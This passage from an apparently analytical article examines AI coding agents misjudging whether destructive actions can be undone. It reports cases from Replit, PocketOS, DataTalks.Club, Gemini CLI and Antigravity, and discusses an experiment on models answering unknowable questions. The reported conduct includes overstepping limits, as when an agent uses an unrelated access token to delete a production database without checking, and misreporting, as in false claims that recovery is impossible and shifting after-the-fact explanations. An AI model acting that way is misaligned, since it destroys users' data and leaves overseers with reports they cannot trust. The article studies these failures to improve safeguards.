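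On 19 July Lemkin posted that the agent had told him Replit's rollback feature didn't cover databases, that a rollback was impossible in this case, and that it had destroyed every version of the database. The rollback then worked. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025) reproduces his post.

Reports differ on how the data was recovered. Fortune (2025) wrote that Lemkin recovered it manually, while SFist (2025) wrote that Replit confirmed it was restored from backup and called the agent's claim a hallucination. Both may describe the same event, since a rollback returns the project to a saved checkpoint. In his own post, the source closest to the event, Lemkin describes a rollback.

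Replit had already documented that a rollback returns an app to an earlier checkpoint and also reverts database changes, according to a passage quoted by The Stack. The passage refers to the development environment, but Lemkin's app used one database for both development and live data, which probably explains why the rollback reached the live records. The agent, which SaaStr says had no access to Replit's documentation on backups and rollback, could have answered that it didn't know.

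This was a false alarm of irreversibility. After a loss, a false alarm can make the loss permanent, because a user who believes it may stop looking for a way to recover. SaaStr says the claim nearly prevented the recovery. Hackaday's *Vibe Coding Goes Wrong As AI Wipes Entire Database* repeated the claim as fact, telling readers that Replit had no rollback feature and that everything was lost.

### Deletions based on unchecked beliefs

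False assurances are harder to document because an agent that wrongly believes an action is safe may take it without comment. Researchers then have to infer the belief from the agent's actions.

Jer Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* describes how, on 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of his company, PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms. The agent, running in Cursor on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. The volume held both the live database and the volume's own backups, and the newest other backup that Crane could find was three months old.

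Crane quotes nothing that the agent wrote before the deletion. When he asked for an explanation afterwards, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked. The recorded command contains the token, the operation `volumeDelete` and the volume's ID, but a reviewer who saw only that command couldn't have told whether the volume belonged to staging or production.

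On 26 February 2026, Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code to deploy a new website with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud servers, databases and networks from written descriptions. To save money, he wanted the site to share infrastructure with DataTalks.Club, his online course platform. According to Tom's Hardware, Claude had advised against this. Grigorev called the sharing his first mistake in an interview with Rootly, *Hey Claude, where's my database?*.

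Fortune (2026) reported that a setup mistake on a new laptop then left Terraform without a correct record of which resources were real, and Grigorev ended up with duplicates. According to BestHub's summary of the incident, he asked Claude to delete them, Claude suggested `terraform destroy`, and he approved. The command deleted the duplicates along with the whole production system, including 2.5 years of homework, projects and leaderboards. The agent had given sound advice earlier but chose a disastrous command. Asking for Grigorev's approval didn't prevent the loss because he also misjudged what the command would delete.

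**Gemini CLI.** Google's command-line agent lost a user's files while trying to move them into a new folder that did not exist, according to a report in the AI Incident Database. On Windows, moving a file to a destination that doesn't exist renames the file instead. Suppose the agent moves `a.txt`, `b.txt` and `c.txt` to a missing folder called `new`:

1. Windows renames `a.txt` to `new`. Nothing is lost yet.
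2. Windows renames `b.txt` to `new`, which overwrites the contents of `a.txt`.
3. Windows renames `c.txt` to `new`, which overwrites the contents of `b.txt`.

Only the text of `c.txt` survives. If the folder had existed, as the agent believed, moving the files back would have restored everything, and the agent would have been right to call the move reversible. A directory listing after the first move would have exposed the error before any data was lost. When the user asked the agent to revert its work, it searched the nonexistent folder and reported that it couldn't find the files.

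In a forum post titled *CRITICAL BUG*, a user of Antigravity, Google's software development agent, describes a deletion with the wrong scope. The agent later said that a syntax error had made Windows apply the delete command to the root of the drive. It called the deletion permanent, then recommended disk recovery as the only way to get the files back. Those two statements are inconsistent, and neither establishes whether the files were recoverable.

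### What an agent's later explanation can show

Crane presents the PocketOS agent's explanation as a written confession. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advises caution because some of the details come from the chatbot itself.

A language model answers "why did you do that?" by generating new text from the conversation so far, which includes the command, its result and the user's upset messages. The answer may be accurate, or it may just be a story that fits the evidence. The Replit agent's two accounts of the empty database show how much such stories can change. A log can confirm or refute "I didn't check", because a check would have left a trace, but it can't confirm "I guessed" or "I panicked".

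The agent's statements about recovery concern the computer system rather than its own past reasoning, so anybody with the right access can test them. In the PocketOS explanation, the agent also wrongly described deleting a database volume as the most irreversible action possible. Railway later recovered the data.

### Copies that the user couldn't see

For 30 hours after the PocketOS deletion, Railway couldn't tell Crane whether recovery was possible. He restored the three-month-old backup and spent a day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

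Railway did eventually recover the database, as Abdelwahab explains on the company's blog in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site, and the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable in the user's dashboard.

Grigorev writes in his newsletter (alexeyondata, *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*) that all of his database's automated snapshots disappeared with the database. He paid for faster support from Amazon Web Services, his cloud provider, which found a snapshot that he couldn't see. The full recovery took about 24 hours.

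Whether these deletions were reversible therefore depends on who was trying to restore the data and how soon it was needed. Neither the agents nor their users could have restored it with the access they had, but the providers' staff could, given a day or more. This is R3, hard to recover, in Waghmare and Sufi's scheme. Calling the deletions reversible would have falsely reassured a rental firm with customers at the counter on Saturday morning. It would also have been wrong to say the data was gone forever, and that might have dissuaded Crane or Grigorev from contacting the provider.

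### Why the judgments go wrong

A model that judges a command by its name can underestimate the harm it could do. `db:push` doesn't suggest deletion, and `move` sounds harmless. `destroy` doesn't show what will be destroyed, and an `npm run` command can do different things in different projects because each project defines its own scripts. Models can also overestimate harm from a command's name, which may be why the GPT-4 model mentioned earlier rated clearing an empty calculator history as significant.

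Waghmare and Sufi therefore conclude that a classifier should treat a command as safe only if it matches a narrow form that someone has established to be safe, not because it lacks a dangerous word. Even a database query that begins with `SELECT`, the keyword for reading data, can change data by calling functions that write. Their classifier gives any unrecognized call the highest class, R4, unless a trusted hint from the tool's developer indicates otherwise.

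Whether a deletion can be undone can depend on details of the deployment that a model may not know. When the PocketOS agent deleted the volume, Railway's dashboard waited 48 hours before deleting anything so that users could change their minds, but deletions requested through the API took effect immediately. After the incident, Railway added the same delay to the API.

That change also affects the training of language models. A model that learned about Railway before April 2026 could have learned correctly that deleting a volume through the programming interface takes effect at once, but the same answer is now a false alarm. A model that learns the new rule still needs to check each case, since it could easily overextend the rule. A Railway customer, docrocket-mad, did something similar after a command destroyed the tables in a live database. The customer cited the company's blog post about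 PocketOS and asked for a restore from the disaster backups. According to the reply marked as the solution, Railway keeps safeguards for deleted volumes but can't reverse a command run inside a working database unless the customer has made backups. The customer answered that the blog post arguably gave the impression of broader protection than Railway provides. The customer had saved a copy of the damaged database's files and was trying to reconstruct the data from its log of changes.

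A documented undo may not be sufficient, because it may have conditions that the documentation leaves out, as with the Git commit made during a merge. A more basic problem is that an action can destroy its own recovery path, as in the two cloud deletions. A check for backups before either deletion would have found some, so a useful check has to cover whether a backup will still exist, and still be within the user's reach, after the action.

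Crane says that Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes its backups. An agent that had read only an accurate page saying that a backup feature existed could still have wrongly concluded that a wiped volume was recoverable. Waghmare and Sufi's scheme allows a lower class for an action if the system saves a copy and confirms it before the action runs. If saving fails, the action returns to its original class. The rule would still need to require that the copy be stored where the action can't reach it.

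The PocketOS agent's instructions also contained a warning. Its explanation quotes a rule against running destructive or irreversible Git commands unless the user asks for them, and Crane says this wording is consistent with Cursor's documented instructions. Read literally, the rule didn't cover a volume deletion, which isn't a Git command. A broader reading would have covered it, but only if the agent had recognized that the deletion was irreversible before running it. Afterwards, the agent called the deletion far worse than a force push, a Git command that can overwrite shared history, but that doesn't show it had made the comparison beforehand.

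### When a correct judgment doesn't control the action

An incident doesn't show whether the agent misjudged the action or would have judged it correctly if asked, but acted without judging it. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (Aggarwal, 2026) separates these two cases in an experiment, but its questions are about share prices, cryptocurrencies, sports results and the weather, and none involves undoing anything.

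In the main experiment, 12 leading models played an analyst whose client asked whether an asset's price would be higher in ten trading days. Aggarwal chose this question because short-term price movements are close to random. Each model could answer with a probability, search the web, or decline to answer on the grounds that nobody can know. He then varied what the model saw.

| What the model received | Share of questions answered |
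|---|---|
| Question only | 6.5% |
| Current price and an earlier price | 14.8% |
| Full panel of market indicators | 54.0% |
| Full panel belonging to a different asset | 3.5% |
| Full panel, with an instruction to judge first whether the answer can be known | 10.2% |
| Full panel, with an instruction to be thorough and diligent | 47.6% |

The models could usually tell that a question was unknowable. When told to classify the question first, they called it unknowable 90% of the time at the full panel and answered only 10.2% of the time, compared with more than half without the instruction. Nearly all of the remaining answers seem to have come from questions that the models had misclassified, since across the bare and full-panel conditions they answered only 4 of the 910 questions that they had called unknowable. Confusion about the panel doesn't explain why they answered so often without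 the instruction, because in a related experiment they got all but one of 859 answers right when the panel did contain the answer.

In a separate test, Aggarwal replaced every number on the panel with values from another date. The models answered 36.8% of the time, compared with 37.6% for the real panel and 24.5% for a shorter one. Three models, all from Anthropic, accounted for most of the increase over the shorter panel, while four never answered and three nearly always did. The same may not happen with shell commands, but if it does, a professional-looking list of backups could make an agent more willing to delete something, even if the list has no bearing on whether the data will survive.

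The definition of "answering" deserves some scepticism because it counts a reply of "51%" as a commitment, although that is a reasonable forecast for a coin flip. When Aggarwal counted only answers at least 15 points away from 50%, the share at the full panel fell from 54.0% to 7.5%. Stated probabilities hardly moved either, with their average distance from 50% rising from 4.7 points with the bare question to 7.7 points with the full panel. For an agent that can delete files, the decision to go ahead matters more than the stated probability, because the agent may still delete a file when it thinks there is only a 50% chance that a backup exists.

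The probabilities were also poorly calibrated. The price rose 35.3% of the time when the models gave a 55–65% chance of a rise, and 66.7% of the time when they gave 35–45%. The average forecast was still close to the overall rate (49.1% against 50.6%), so comparing only the averages would not have revealed the problem. A reversibility judge could pass the same check while giving its highest scores to the wrong actions. The reversed pattern may be partly due to chance, because the forecasts cover only 40 cases and the models tended to agree with one another. If prices that had been rising mostly fell in that period, a model that followed trends would look worse than random.

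No search can reveal next month's price, so the right response is to decline. But an agent can usually find out whether a deletion is reversible by running `git status`, reading the provider's documentation or looking up which environment a volume belongs to. The PocketOS agent needed to make such a check. Aggarwal's experiment scores both declining and searching as not answering, so it doesn't show whether models would make the right checks.

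A tester could easily adapt the instruction to judge first by letting agents work in a copy of a real system and recording which destructive commands they run. In a second set of runs, the agents would have to state, before each command, who could restore the data and how. If destructive mistakes fell sharply, the agents could already judge whether data was recoverable but weren't doing so. If the agents gave confident but wrong answers and went ahead, they would need better information about the system.

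The answer format may also matter. Aggarwal trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 540 invented cases, mostly about dice, coins, jars and timers. The model then declined every unknowable question in the original 40 cases. The improvement disappeared when the required output format left no room for reasoning, and in one run of a variant of the training, the model answered all 48 unknowable questions. A guard that must reply with only "reversible" or "irreversible" also uses a format that leaves no room for reasoning. One small model is weak evidence, but the effect would be easy to test on reversibility prompts.

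### Errors by type of estimator

A single lookup could often supply a fact that a language model doesn't know or hasn't checked. It would help a learned estimator less, because it wouldn't reveal what the agents in its data never tried. The table lists the errors of both. Only the filters based on a world model have error rates measured against a known answer, and those measurements come from a simulated car.

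| Method | How it can wrongly rule out recovery | How it can wrongly promise recovery | Evidence for the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model judgment | Doesn't know about a rollback feature or a provider's hidden copy | Judges by the command's name, or assumes its scope, a surviving backup or the success of an earlier command | Individual incidents, which give no rates |
| Precedence estimator | Agents in the data could have undone the action but rarely did | The recorded state leaves out what the action destroyed, such as a file's contents | Worked examples, and agents' performance on small tasks |
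| Running count of returns | The agent doesn't try to return, or returns after the deadline | The recorded state leaves out what the action destroyed | Two small tasks, in which a penalty based on the count alone lowered the reward |
| Value of a reset policy | The policy hasn't yet learned a way back that exists | The network gives too high a value to an unfamiliar state | Counts of manual resets, which don't separate the two errors |
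| Safety critic | With too long a horizon, safe states also get high risk scores | It warns too late, or nobody labelled that type of failure | On a surgical robot, it gave no warning before any recorded violation |
| Safety filter based on a world model | It treats unfamiliar but safe situations as failures | The world model predicts an escape that doesn't exist | 7% false alarms and 5% false assurances at the calibrated threshold, and 2% and 57% at a higher one |
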